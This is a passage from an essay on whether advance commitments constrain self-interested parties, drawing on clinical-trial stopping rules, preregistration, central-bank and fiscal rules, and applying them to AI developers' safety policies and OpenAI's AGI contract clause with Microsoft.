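The closest evidence about organisations comes from pay disputes between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, reviewed in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997). Researchers asked each side which nearby districts were comparable to its own. The districts that unions listed paid their teachers $711 a year more on average than those the boards listed. If average pay on the union's list was $1,000 higher than on the board's, a strike was about 49 per cent more likely than if the two lists matched. As Autor points out, this wasn't an experiment, and either side might have given a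 strategic answer. Still, both sides had real money at stake and disagreed about something that sounds like a matter of fact.

Experiments on groups give some reason to doubt that a board would correct the errors of its individual members. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig paid people according to the die roll they reported, first alone and then after chatting in a small group. People lied more after chatting. Group members came up with more arguments for lying than for honesty, and many afterwards thought lying was more acceptable. Glen Whyte found in 1993 that groups were also more likely than individuals to put more money into a failing project. Neither experiment included a member whose job was to object, so a board with a truly independent director might do better.

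No experiment appears to have varied when real directors learn what a decision is worth to their company. Companies could also rarely copy the most favourable laboratory condition, in which students read the lawsuit without a side and didn't know whether they would gain from a high award or a low one. An AI developer writing a safety policy may not know how soon the policy will become expensive, or how expensive, but it already knows that a pause would cost it money. To get closer to the students' position, it would have to let people outside the company write the policy's trigger.

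## Stopping rules and preregistration in research

Medical researchers have let outsiders judge some of their results for decades. They usually want a treatment to work, because success brings publications, funding and sometimes profit, and they can often find a respectable reason to run another test or report a different measurement. They also leave written plans that others can compare with what they did. Research therefore offers better evidence than most fields on whether advance commitments restrain people who sincerely believe they are following the facts.

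### The cost of looking early

By convention, researchers call a difference between two groups statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A single test of a useless drug therefore has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting that the drug has an effect. If the researchers instead test the data five times as it comes in, and stop as soon as they find a significant difference, the risk is higher because any of the five tests could give a wrong result.

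In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated testing raises the false-positive rate. Five equally spaced tests raise it to about 14 per cent. Five unrelated tests would raise it to 23 per cent, but repeated tests tend to agree because each includes the data from the earlier ones, as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, the rate is 19 per cent for ten tests and 37 per cent for a hundred, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of tests grows.

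Few researchers who add participants and test again think they are cheating. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that they often regard the practice as a legitimate way to make a study more sensitive. More data does normally make a conclusion more reliable, but the problem is that they collect more only when they dislike the answer.

*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that repeated testing also makes real effects easier to detect. The damage therefore depends partly on how many of the ideas researchers test are true.

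### Stopping boundaries

Researchers could avoid the problem by testing only once, at the end. But in a trial of a drug that might save lives, this could mean giving half the patients the worse treatment for years after the answer was clear. Statisticians therefore designed group-sequential boundaries, which let researchers test the data several times but require stronger evidence at each test than a single test would, so that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5 per cent.

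Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one of the best-known boundaries in 1979. It is set in standard errors, a unit based on how much the difference between the groups would typically vary by chance. A single test at the 5 per cent level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. With five equally spaced looks, O'Brien and Fleming require 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors at look *k*. The p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

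| Look | False-positive rate so far if every test uses the 5% level | Standard errors O'Brien and Fleming require | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 13% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

Under this formula, the average difference between the groups has to be five times as large at the first look as at the last. Early stops are therefore rare, which is sensible because a handful of deaths can swing an early result. The final test is almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one, but a trial that ends with a p-value of 0.045 fails, though it would have passed without the earlier looks.

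The statistician Stuart Pocock had suggested a simpler boundary in 1977, with the same p-value threshold at every look (about 0.016 for five looks). He came to think that even this was usually too lenient for stopping a trial because a drug seemed to work. In *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit* (2005), he preferred the Haybittle-Peto rule, which requires a p-value below 0.001 at any early look.

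### Who decides whether to stop

In most large trials, a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who don't run the trial, applies the stopping boundary. Pocock calls it essential that only they see the results for each treatment group during the trial, but he adds that a substantial minority of major trials seemed to have no such committee.

*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Candesartan in Heart Failure Assessment* (Pocock, Wang and colleagues, 2005) describes the work of the committee that monitored the CHARM programme, three linked trials that compared the drug candesartan with a placebo in 7,599 people with heart failure. The committee's three members, two doctors and Pocock, received a safety report every month and met twice a year to study fuller results. An analyst independent of the sponsor, AstraZeneca, prepared the reports and labelled the groups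 A and B. The members could ask which group was taking the drug, and did so at the second analysis.

AstraZeneca's representatives and the trial's leaders attended separate sessions about recruitment and organisation. AstraZeneca stood to gain from an early announcement that its drug saved lives. If its managers had seen a promising early result, they might have found good reasons to stop at once, or to measure something else if they then saw the benefit shrink. Because they saw neither, they couldn't tell which decision would favour the company, much like the students who read the lawsuit before learning which side they were on. The committee could only recommend, but a sponsor that hasn't seen the results has little basis for disagreeing.

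The committee, the sponsor and the trial's leaders agreed on a charter in advance. To stop early because the drug worked, the committee needed a p-value for deaths below 0.001, or below 0.0001 in the first 18 months. It also needed "proof beyond a reasonable doubt" that was likely to change how doctors treated patients. If the drug seemed to be killing people, a p-value below 0.01 was enough to stop the trial after the first 18 months.

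### A trial that continued past its boundary

| CHARM analysis | Deaths on candesartan | Deaths on placebo | Estimated reduction in death rate | p-value | Boundary for benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | 76 | 123 | 37% | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| July 2000 | 133 | 198 | 34% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| March 2001 | 260 | 339 | 24% | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| August 2001 | 387 | 474 | 20% | 0.00103 | 0.001 |
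| Final | 886 | 945 | 9% | 0.055 | None |

In March 2001 the results crossed the boundary, but the committee voted unanimously to continue, giving five reasons. Two of the three trials didn't show a significant reduction in deaths even by the ordinary 5 per cent standard. Many reports of other serious events still had to be checked. Patients had taken the drug for only a short time, though the programme was meant to study its effects over two years or more. No earlier trial had shown that candesartan helped such patients to survive, and a small one had found hints of the opposite. Finally, the members knew that trials stopped early tend to exaggerate benefits.

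By August the p-value was just above the boundary again, and by the end the reduction in deaths was no longer significant. Stopping in 2001 would have left doctors with a badly inflated estimate of the drug's effect on deaths. Few patients seem to have died because the trial continued, since the published counts show slightly more deaths on candesartan than on placebo after the March 2001 analysis (626 against 606). Patients on placebo may still have been worse off, because over the whole programme 34.5 per cent of them died of cardiovascular disease or went into hospital with worsening heart failure, compared with 30.2 per cent of those on the drug.

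This account comes from the committee itself, and a good result doesn't prove that a decision was sound. Two of the five reasons were foreseeable. The committee knew from the start that it wanted two years of data and that early results exaggerate, so it could have written a minimum follow-up period into the charter. Pocock and colleagues reply that no statistical guideline can cover every contingency. The committee also didn't technically break its rule, because the charter made crossing the boundary necessary but not sufficient for stopping. It used discretion it had reserved in advance, and it had no evident commercial reason to want the trial to continue, so its reasons deserve much more trust than the same reasons would have deserved from AstraZeneca's marketing department.

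Committees also sometimes stop a trial that the plan would have continued. In the ASCOT trial, which Pocock also describes, 19,342 people with high blood pressure took treatments based on either amlodipine or atenolol. The groups never differed significantly on the main outcome, major coronary events. But people on atenolol had more strokes and, after some months, a significantly higher death rate, so the trial ended early. Pocock thinks the importance of the findings justified this, though a sceptic could say that a committee that may act on any outcome has much the same freedom as a researcher who chooses an outcome after seeing the results.

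When a trial crosses its stopping boundary also depends on how quickly investigators report their data. In RALES, another heart-failure trial, the board recommended stopping after the results crossed the boundary at the fifth analysis. Simulations in *Experience collecting interim data on mortality* showed that the board might have recommended stopping one analysis earlier if investigators had reported every death within 24 hours, as the protocol required.

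### Why trials that stop early exaggerate

Trials stop early for benefit when their results look unusually good, and some of that apparent benefit is likely to be luck. Pocock cites a review by Montori and colleagues in which the typical trial that stopped early had recorded only 66 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. With so few events, a p-value below 0.001 requires a split of at least 46 to 20, or a risk reduction of at least 57 per cent. A trial of this size that stops at that threshold must therefore report a very large benefit, even if the real one is modest.

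In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 trials on the same questions that had not. The relative risks in the trials that stopped early were on average 29 per cent lower, which made the treatments look better. Critics objected that this comparison overstates the bias, because trials that run to the end are disproportionately those that never had a run of good results by chance. Either way, researchers can still overestimate a real effect when they use a stopping boundary, which only limits how often they announce an effect that doesn't exist.

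An exaggerated effect matters less when researchers stop a trial for harm, because patients lose less from an overcautious halt than from a dangerous drug. CHARM reflects this by requiring weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. A rule that halts work on an AI model at a capability threshold is closer to a rule for stopping for harm.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Stopping rules don't prevent researchers from choosing afterwards which result to emphasise. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and the width of arteries, and one of these may improve by chance. A 1997 US law led to the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers declare before they have results which measure is their primary outcome, the one by which they will judge the treatment.

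Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none had registered in advance and 17 (57 per cent) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had registered in advance, and only 2 (8 per cent) reported such a benefit.

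The later trials also contain a clue to the cause, because in 12 of the 25 a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome at the end, nearly half of the later trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate. Better hospitals or weaker drugs can't explain this, because the evidence comes from within the same trials. It doesn't prove that the researchers would have switched outcomes.

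The comparison over time is weaker. Registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around then could have caused the fall. Kaplan and Irvin mention that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and that the institute had become more directly involved in running trials. They found no change in how often trials used a placebo, and they do not claim that registration caused the fall.

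The outcomes measured also changed. On a rough count from the published tables, about half of the earlier trials measured a treatment's effect on something like weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measures are easier to improve than survival, but this change can't account for most of the fall in reported benefits. Among trials that counted deaths or serious illness, about 7 of 14 reported a benefit before 2000, compared with 1 of 21 afterwards.

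### Registered Reports

Preregistration, used in psychology and other fields, works on the same principle. Researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes a format that goes further, the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the study begins and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

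*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The data supported it in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Researchers may doubt the earlier studies that some Registered Reports repeat, which could account for part of the gap. In a preprint of the paper, however, the gap remained nearly as large without direct replications, at 96 against 50 per cent.

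The two sets of papers weren't matched by journal or topic. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. The Registered Reports again had fewer supported hypotheses. They don't seem to be worse research, though. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports as more rigorous than comparable papers and no less novel.

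But researchers may choose the format for ideas they expect to fail. Parapsychology provides an unusual check, because most scientists think all of its hypotheses are false. If they are right, unbiased tests should produce significant results about 5 per cent of the time. The paper *Registered reports* analysed a parapsychology journal that had tried an early version of the format. Of 131 tests in the journal's registered papers, 8.4 per cent were significant, compared with 28.4 per cent of 232 tests in its other papers. The topic of the experiments didn't explain the difference.

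None of these comparisons isolates the effect of making a commitment. Ordinary journals may reject studies that find nothing, or researchers may never submit them, so the 96 per cent figure is partly due to null results going unpublished. Registered Reports also restrict researchers and, at the same time, remove much of their motive to bend the analysis, because the journal promises to publish whatever the result.

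Preregistration without that arrangement has a less impressive record. In *Preregistration in Practice* (2024), Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but reported positive results just as often.

### Departures that nobody declares

A plan restrains researchers only if they follow it or admit that they haven't. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked each of the 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against its earlier protocol or register entry. They counted a change as correct reporting if the trial's authors declared it, since researchers often have good reasons to change a plan.

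Even by this standard, 58 of the trials needed a correction. They correctly reported 76 per cent of their planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. On average, each also included 5.4 new outcomes that were not identified as new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of these letters, none of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *JAMA*.

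Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* reasonably objected that register entries are often vague or out of date and that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. Other replies were less convincing. Two journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, though the papers they published included several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* said interested readers could compare the documents, but this took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

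COMPare didn't examine motives, and some of the omissions were probably careless. But carelessness alone should favour neither positive nor negative results. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier audits, in which a median of 31 per cent of trials had changed a primary outcome. Eight of the audits also checked the direction of the changes, which favoured significant results in about half the trials.

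Psychologists also depart from their preregistered plans. In 2021 Aline Claesen and colleagues examined 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the others, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. Some plans are too vague to check. O'Mahony cites work by Bakker and colleagues in which readers' agreement on the number of hypotheses in a preregistration was as low as 14 per cent.

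### The features that seem to matter

Writing a plan down seems to achieve fairly little by itself. The arrangements with the best record, monitoring committees and Registered Reports, supplement the plan in several ways.

Advance commitments are easier to check when they have a measurable trigger, or at least a plan that reviewers have tested for clarity. CHARM's committee couldn't deny that the results had crossed its stopping boundary, so it had to explain why it was continuing the trial. If readers can't agree on how many hypotheses a plan contains, nobody can show that its author abandoned one.

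They also give the decision to people who don't gain from a particular answer. In CHARM, the company that stood to gain couldn't see the evidence. Researchers who preregister on their own still judge for themselves whether they have kept to the plan.

A public record makes departures from a plan detectable, and COMPare would have been impossible without one. But somebody has to compare the record with what happened, preferably while the comparison can still affect the outcome. Editors of Registered Reports check before they publish, but COMPare checked after publication, and most of the journals' readers never saw a correction.

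Nobody has tested these features separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. Of these features, OpenAI's assist clause has only the public record. With Registered Reports, a journal can offer researchers the same reward for either result, but an AI company would still usually earn more by continuing than by stopping, even if its promise were better drafted.

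## What monetary and fiscal rules show

Governments can also gain, at least for a while, by breaking their promises. A central bank that has promised low inflation can briefly boost the economy by creating more money than people expect, and a finance minister can win votes with borrowed money. Economists have studied these temptations since the 1970s and produced the most developed theory of why an institution might bind itself.

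*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government's freedom to choose its policy later can do harm now, because people act on what they expect it to do. Before then, as Fischer (1988) recalls, a rule seemed to add nothing, since a central bank could always use its discretion to adopt a policy it thought desirable.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once houses are there, the government ought to protect them with dams. If people were sure it wouldn't build them, they would live elsewhere. Because they know it will, they build on the flood plain and the government has to pay for dams, even though it makes the best available decision at each point.

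Strotz's consumer abandons his plan because he values a pleasure more as it gets closer. Kydland and Prescott's government also abandons its plan, even though its aims never change and it is not short-sighted.

### A promise of zero inflation

In the standard version of the model, a central bank tries to minimise the loss

½[π² + λ(a(π − πᵉ) − k)²]

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. If prices rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper for firms, so firms hire more people and produce more. The term a(π − πᵉ) is this extra output. The bank wants output k above its normal level, perhaps because taxes discourage work. λ is the weight it gives to output relative to inflation.

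People form their expectations first, and the bank then chooses the inflation rate that minimises its loss:

π = λa(k + aπᵉ) / (1 + λa²)

With the invented values λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, the formula becomes (4 + πᵉ)/3. If people expect no inflation, the bank chooses 1.33 per cent. But people who understand this will expect 1.33 per cent, and the bank will then choose 1.78. The process settles at 2 per cent, the only rate at which the bank does what people expect. In general, this rate is λak.

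| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Extra output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2% | 2% | 0 | 6 |
| A kept promise of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 | 4 |
| A surprise breach of that promise | 0% | 1.33% | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Under discretion the country gets 2 per cent inflation and no extra output, because people expect the inflation. If the bank promises zero inflation and keeps its promise, the country avoids the inflation, but output is still below the level the bank would like.

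Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, call the gain from breaking the promise the temptation. In this example it is 1.33, the difference between a loss of 4 and a loss of 2.67. Even a well-meaning bank faces it, since in the model surprise inflation leaves the public better off that year. Governments also benefit because surprise inflation reduces the real value of their debts. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each unexpected percentage point of inflation would have saved it about $10 billion.

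Barro and Gordon then asked whether a bank might keep its promise without any law, just to protect its reputation. They assumed that after a breach people would expect the discretionary rate for one period, and then trust the bank again. With the numbers above, a breach lowers the bank's loss by 1.33 this year and raises it by 2 the next, from 4 to 6. The bank will keep its word if it gives next year's losses at least two-thirds of the weight it gives this year's.

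In Barro and Gordon's own version, where the benefit of surprise inflation is proportional to its size, reputation is never quite enough to sustain zero inflation. The gain from breaking the promise equals the later loss, but the bank gives that loss less weight because it comes later. The bank can still credibly promise a low rate above zero. If its discretionary rate is 2 per cent and it counts next year's losses at 90 per cent of their value, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is about 0.1 per cent. If it counts them at 50 per cent, the lowest is about 0.7 per cent. Reputation therefore works less well when the bank gives more weight to the present, which Barro and Gordon used to explain why governments print so much money in wartime.

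### Stricter bankers and escape clauses

A government could also appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, as Rogoff (1985) proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. If the banker's λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, discretionary inflation in the example falls from 2 per cent to 0.4. The drawback is that when something like an oil crisis cuts output, the banker allows less inflation than the public would accept to save jobs. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation more weight than the public does, but does not care about inflation alone.

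A rigid rule is even worse at handling a crisis. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, therefore combined a simple rule for normal times with a power to override it, at some loss to the bank, after a large shock such as a war, a market panic or another rare event for which nobody can write detailed instructions in advance. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, reached a similar result with a strict banker whom the government can dismiss at some loss to itself. In an extreme crisis the banker gives way, because otherwise the government would accept that loss and dismiss the banker.

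Suppose nine years in ten are calm, and in the other one a shock raises or lowers output by 6 points, with equal odds. People form their expectations before they know what kind of year it will be. The average losses are then as follows.

| Policy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Discretion | 6.6 |
| Zero inflation whatever happens | 4.9 |
| Strict banker (λ = 0.1) | 4.8 |
| Zero inflation except in crisis years | 4.7 |
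| Perfectly binding rule with the best response to every shock | 4.6 |

The escape clause does slightly better than the rigid rule if the bank saves it for real crises, but worse once the bank invokes it in more than about 12 per cent of calm years. The interested company in the earlier example found a persuasive case for breaking its rule on 60 per cent of the occasions when breaking it was wrong. If the bank likewise invoked its clause in 60 per cent of calm years, the average loss would rise to about 5.7, even if it inflated no more in those years than it would under ordinary discretion.

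How much freedom a central bank should have also depends on what it knows. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) models a bank with information about the economy that the public can't check. The best arrangement was a cap on inflation, below which the bank could do as it liked. The stronger the bank's temptation to inflate relative to the value of its private information, the less freedom it should have, and if the temptation is strong enough, it should have none. AI developers know a lot about their models that outsiders don't, which is an argument for giving them discretion, but they also have a lot to gain by misusing it.

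### Leaving gold and going back

Governments used something like Flood and Isard's clause long before anyone modelled it. Under the gold standard, a country promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that it was understood that a government could suspend this promise in a major war, provided it returned to the old price once the emergency had passed.

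Britain suspended payments in gold in February 1797, after a run on its banks and amid fears of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last a few months, but it lasted 24 years. After the war ended in 1815, attempts to set a date for the return in 1816 and 1818 ended in postponements, which Bordo and Kydland count as lapses into discretion. Britain resumed payments in 1821 at the old price. The United States suspended payments in 1862. Over the following years Congress alternately withdrew paper money and issued more of it, and the law that set the date for resumption passed by a single vote. Payments resumed in 1879.

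Going back to gold was hard because prices usually had to fall first, and that difficulty is a large part of what made the exception believable. Bordo and Kydland suggest that Britain's return in 1821 may have helped it borrow for the First World War. Britain suspended payments again in 1914 and returned at the old price in 1925, against the advice of John Maynard Keynes. The return brought a painful deflation, and Britain left gold for good in 1931. An AI developer that invoked an exception could earn the same kind of trust only by restoring its original safeguards afterwards, when it would prefer not to.

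Bordo and Kydland also discuss governments that change the terms of a promise because they have learned something. If people accept the explanation, they behave much as if the new terms had applied from the start. If they suspect an excuse, they begin to expect more excuses. Anthropic faced both reactions when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the model implies that even a revision made for good reasons can make a company less credible.

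### Independent central banks

Most countries now leave monetary policy to a central bank that politicians can't easily instruct. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, whose banks were among the least independent. Growth was no lower or less stable in countries with independent banks.

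A correlation across 16 countries could have many causes. Nagel (2026), in *Central bank independence*, reviews the objections. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries whose financial sectors strongly oppose inflation tend to get both independent central banks and low inflation, so the law itself might explain little of the difference. Most later studies that try to allow for such common causes still find an effect, though often a smaller one. A 2010 study of more than 100 countries by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan found a significant effect in only a minority of them. Nagel, who as president of Germany's Bundesbank has an interest in the answer, reports the contrary findings fairly but concludes that independence remains crucial.

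Newer research covers more countries and longer periods. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that reforms giving central banks more independence improved monetary discipline, most of all in democracies. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) found that the effect on inflation is much larger in the long run than in the short run. In a European Central Bank analysis described in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), banks that scored higher on 42 criteria of legal independence kept inflation closer to their official targets. The analysis treats a small gap between inflation and the target as a sign of credibility, but a bank may also hit its target because nothing went wrong that year.

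Legal independence can also mean little in practice. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found in 1992 that it didn't predict inflation in developing countries, but how often governments replaced their central bank governors did. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021 while the law still described the bank as independent, and inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022. Eijffinger and de Haan's *Central bank independence* cites a count of legal reforms after 2016 in which independence rose in 35 cases and fell in only 7, but a count of laws would miss much of what happened in Turkey.

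Nagel describes Bundesbank research on how markets reacted when President Trump put pressure on the Federal Reserve after returning to office in 2025. Government bond yields, share prices and the dollar fell, and gold rose. Expected inflation didn't rise, though the simple model predicts that it would. Investors seem to have worried more about whether American institutions would withstand the pressure than about a burst of inflation.

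### Inflation targets

Inflation targeting is a compromise in the old argument between fixed rules and discretion. The government or the central bank announces a target, often 2 per cent, and the bank decides how to reach it and how quickly to return to it after a shock. New Zealand adopted the first such system in 1990. Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin called the approach "constrained discretion".

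Inflation targeting has a good record, but the record is hard to interpret. Inflation fell in most countries that adopted a target in the 1990s, but it also fell in many that didn't. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared 20 rich countries and found that the countries with targets had improved more mainly because they had started from a worse position. After allowing for that, they found no clear benefit from targeting.

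The penalties are also mild. If inflation in the United Kingdom misses the 2 per cent target by more than a percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England must write the government an open letter explaining why and what the bank will do about it. The rule required only a letter even when inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) argue in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that explanations aren't enough and that it should be possible to sanction a bank that misses its objectives. But even a letter puts some pressure on the bank when everyone can see the inflation figure the governor has to explain. Anthropic is also supposed to justify its decisions publicly in its Risk Reports, but readers have no agreed number to hold it to.

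### Deficit limits in Europe

Governments have been much less willing to hand over control of taxes and spending, so they mostly bind themselves with numerical limits. Members of the European Union agreed in the 1990s to keep their yearly deficits below 3 per cent of GDP and their debts below 60 per cent, or at least falling towards that level. Germany pushed hardest to enforce these limits through the Stability and Growth Pact.

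By 2003 Germany and France were over the deficit limit. The European Commission wanted to move them a step closer to sanctions, but the EU's finance ministers voted to put the procedure on hold. The EU's highest court annulled part of that decision in 2004. Governments loosened the rules in 2005, then tightened them after the debt crisis that began in Greece and made it harder for ministers to block a fine. In 2016 Spain and Portugal became liable for fines under the new procedure, and the EU set the amount at zero. No government paid a fine for its deficit in the pact's first quarter-century.

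Overall, governments complied with the EU's fiscal rules only a little more than half the time between 1998 and 2019, according to a database kept by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an advisory watchdog. The rules have still been of some use. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found in 2018 that the 3 per cent deficit limit had reduced the number of large deficits, but it had also reduced the number of surpluses, as if some governments had treated the limit as a target.

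The EU has also used its exceptions heavily. It activated a general escape clause in March 2020 because of the pandemic and kept it active until the end of 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and the energy crisis for the later extensions. New rules took effect in April 2024, with a separate spending path for each country. In July 2025 the EU let 15 countries depart from those paths to spend more on defence. The EU had a serious reason for each decision, but the ordinary rules applied in full for little more than one of those five years.

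The pact's main weakness is that the ministers who vote on one country's deficit know they may need leniency for their own. Governments also supply the figures. In October 2009 Greece raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent of GDP, and the final figure was higher still. If a government can misreport something as easy to count as its own borrowing, outsiders have reason to be careful with a company's account of what its unreleased model can do.

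### Germany's debt brake

Germany put a stricter rule into its constitution in 2009. The "debt brake" limited the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35 per cent of GDP. Parliament could suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an emergency beyond the state's control, and did so during the pandemic.

The Constitutional Court enforced this rule in November 2023, when it stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The government had to rework its budgets, and the dispute over money that followed helped bring down the coalition a year later. The judges did not stand to gain from the spending, and they had the power to strike down the transfer. The EU's finance ministers had no motive to overrule one another in this way, and not quite enough power to do so.

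The brake didn't last in its original form. In the February 2025 election campaign, Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats promised to keep it. Nine days after winning, Merz announced a plan to exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from it and to borrow a further €500 billion for infrastructure. An amendment needed a two-thirds majority in parliament, and parties that might block it held more than a third of the seats in the new one. His party therefore called back the outgoing parliament, which passed the amendment on 18 March.

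Merz had a good argument on defence, because Russia was at war in Europe and the United States had just cast doubt on its protection. The infrastructure fund is harder to explain as a response to news, since German bridges and railways had been deteriorating for years. The fund also helped him form a coalition with the Social Democrats, who wanted it. The supermajority requirement forced him to win over his opponents in public, which is a check on a government acting alone. But it couldn't stop a change that several large parties wanted, and the constitution didn't require them to wait for the new parliament.

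### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Kydland, Prescott and the economists who followed them wrote about governments, so applying their results to AI is an inference. It works best where other people act on what they expect a developer to do, because in Kydland and Prescott's analysis discretion does no harm if nobody's earlier decisions depend on the later policy. Expectations do matter in AI. If investors assume that a company will release its next model whatever the tests show, they will pay for data centres, and a pause will then hurt more people, much as houses on the flood plain make it harder to refuse a dam. Legislators may also decide against writing a law because they expect a company to keep its word.

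A developer also faces a similar temptation, since it gains trust by promising to pause and can gain again by releasing the model anyway. Barro and Gordon's result about weaker promises lends some support to Anthropic's retreat in February 2026, because a modest promise that a company will keep can be worth more than a strict one that nobody believes. Delegation also has at least a formal parallel in AI. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who hold no stake in the company, resemble independent central bankers in some ways, though they have far less power over daily decisions.

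The model is much less useful for understanding rationalization, because its central bank always knows when it is breaking its commitment. The example of a bank that invokes its escape clause in calm years gives only a rough idea of the damage that self-deception could do.

It also helps that people can observe inflation. Statistical offices publish it every month, usually without the central bank's involvement, and anyone who shops can see prices change. AI developers, by contrast, run many of the important tests on their own models, and experts disagree about what the results mean. The EU's experience with deficits is probably a better guide to AI commitments than its experience with inflation.

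Barro and Gordon note that their reputation mechanism breaks down if everyone knows when the game will end, because in the last round there is no future trust to lose. OpenAI's assist clause applies when a rival is close to building AGI, which the people involved may well regard as the last round. If they expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage, they have little reason to protect their reputation.

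A developer that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. Central banks don't face that pressure, because a country that keeps inflation low while its neighbours let prices rise loses little and may attract their savers. This difference favours rules that bind all developers at once, although the EU's record shows that a shared rule can still fail if the parties judge one another's compliance.

The most important difference may be that an AI mistake could be permanent. In Barro and Gordon's model, the central bank recovers its reputation after one bad period, and Britain left the gold standard for 24 years and then returned. If a developer released an AI model that caused a catastrophe, there might be no chance to restore the old rule, and punishing the company afterwards would do little good. That is a reason to make exceptions harder to invoke than a central bank's. But it also makes Karnofsky's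 worry about careless rivals more serious, and an economic model with a single policymaker can't settle which danger is greater.

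## Whether triggers can be defined and judged

No official statistic measures how close a company is to AGI, so an AI developer that wants to bind itself has to describe in advance something nobody has seen yet and choose who will judge whether it has arrived. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to do this in a contract worth billions of dollars. Their attempt is unusually good evidence of whether this can be done, because both companies could afford excellent lawyers and both stood to lose a lot from a vague term.

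### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and the licences it received covered only technology that fell short of AGI. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had "attained AGI", using much the same definition as the Charter. Microsoft would have no licence to anything they judged to be AGI.

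Mezha's summary of a Wired investigation describes further terms. Besides declaring AGI, the board could judge whether it was "sufficient", meaning able to generate more than $100 billion in profit. That judgment required Microsoft's agreement, which Microsoft couldn't withhold without good reason, and a court would settle any dispute. Microsoft also promised not to build AGI on its own until the contract ended in 2030.

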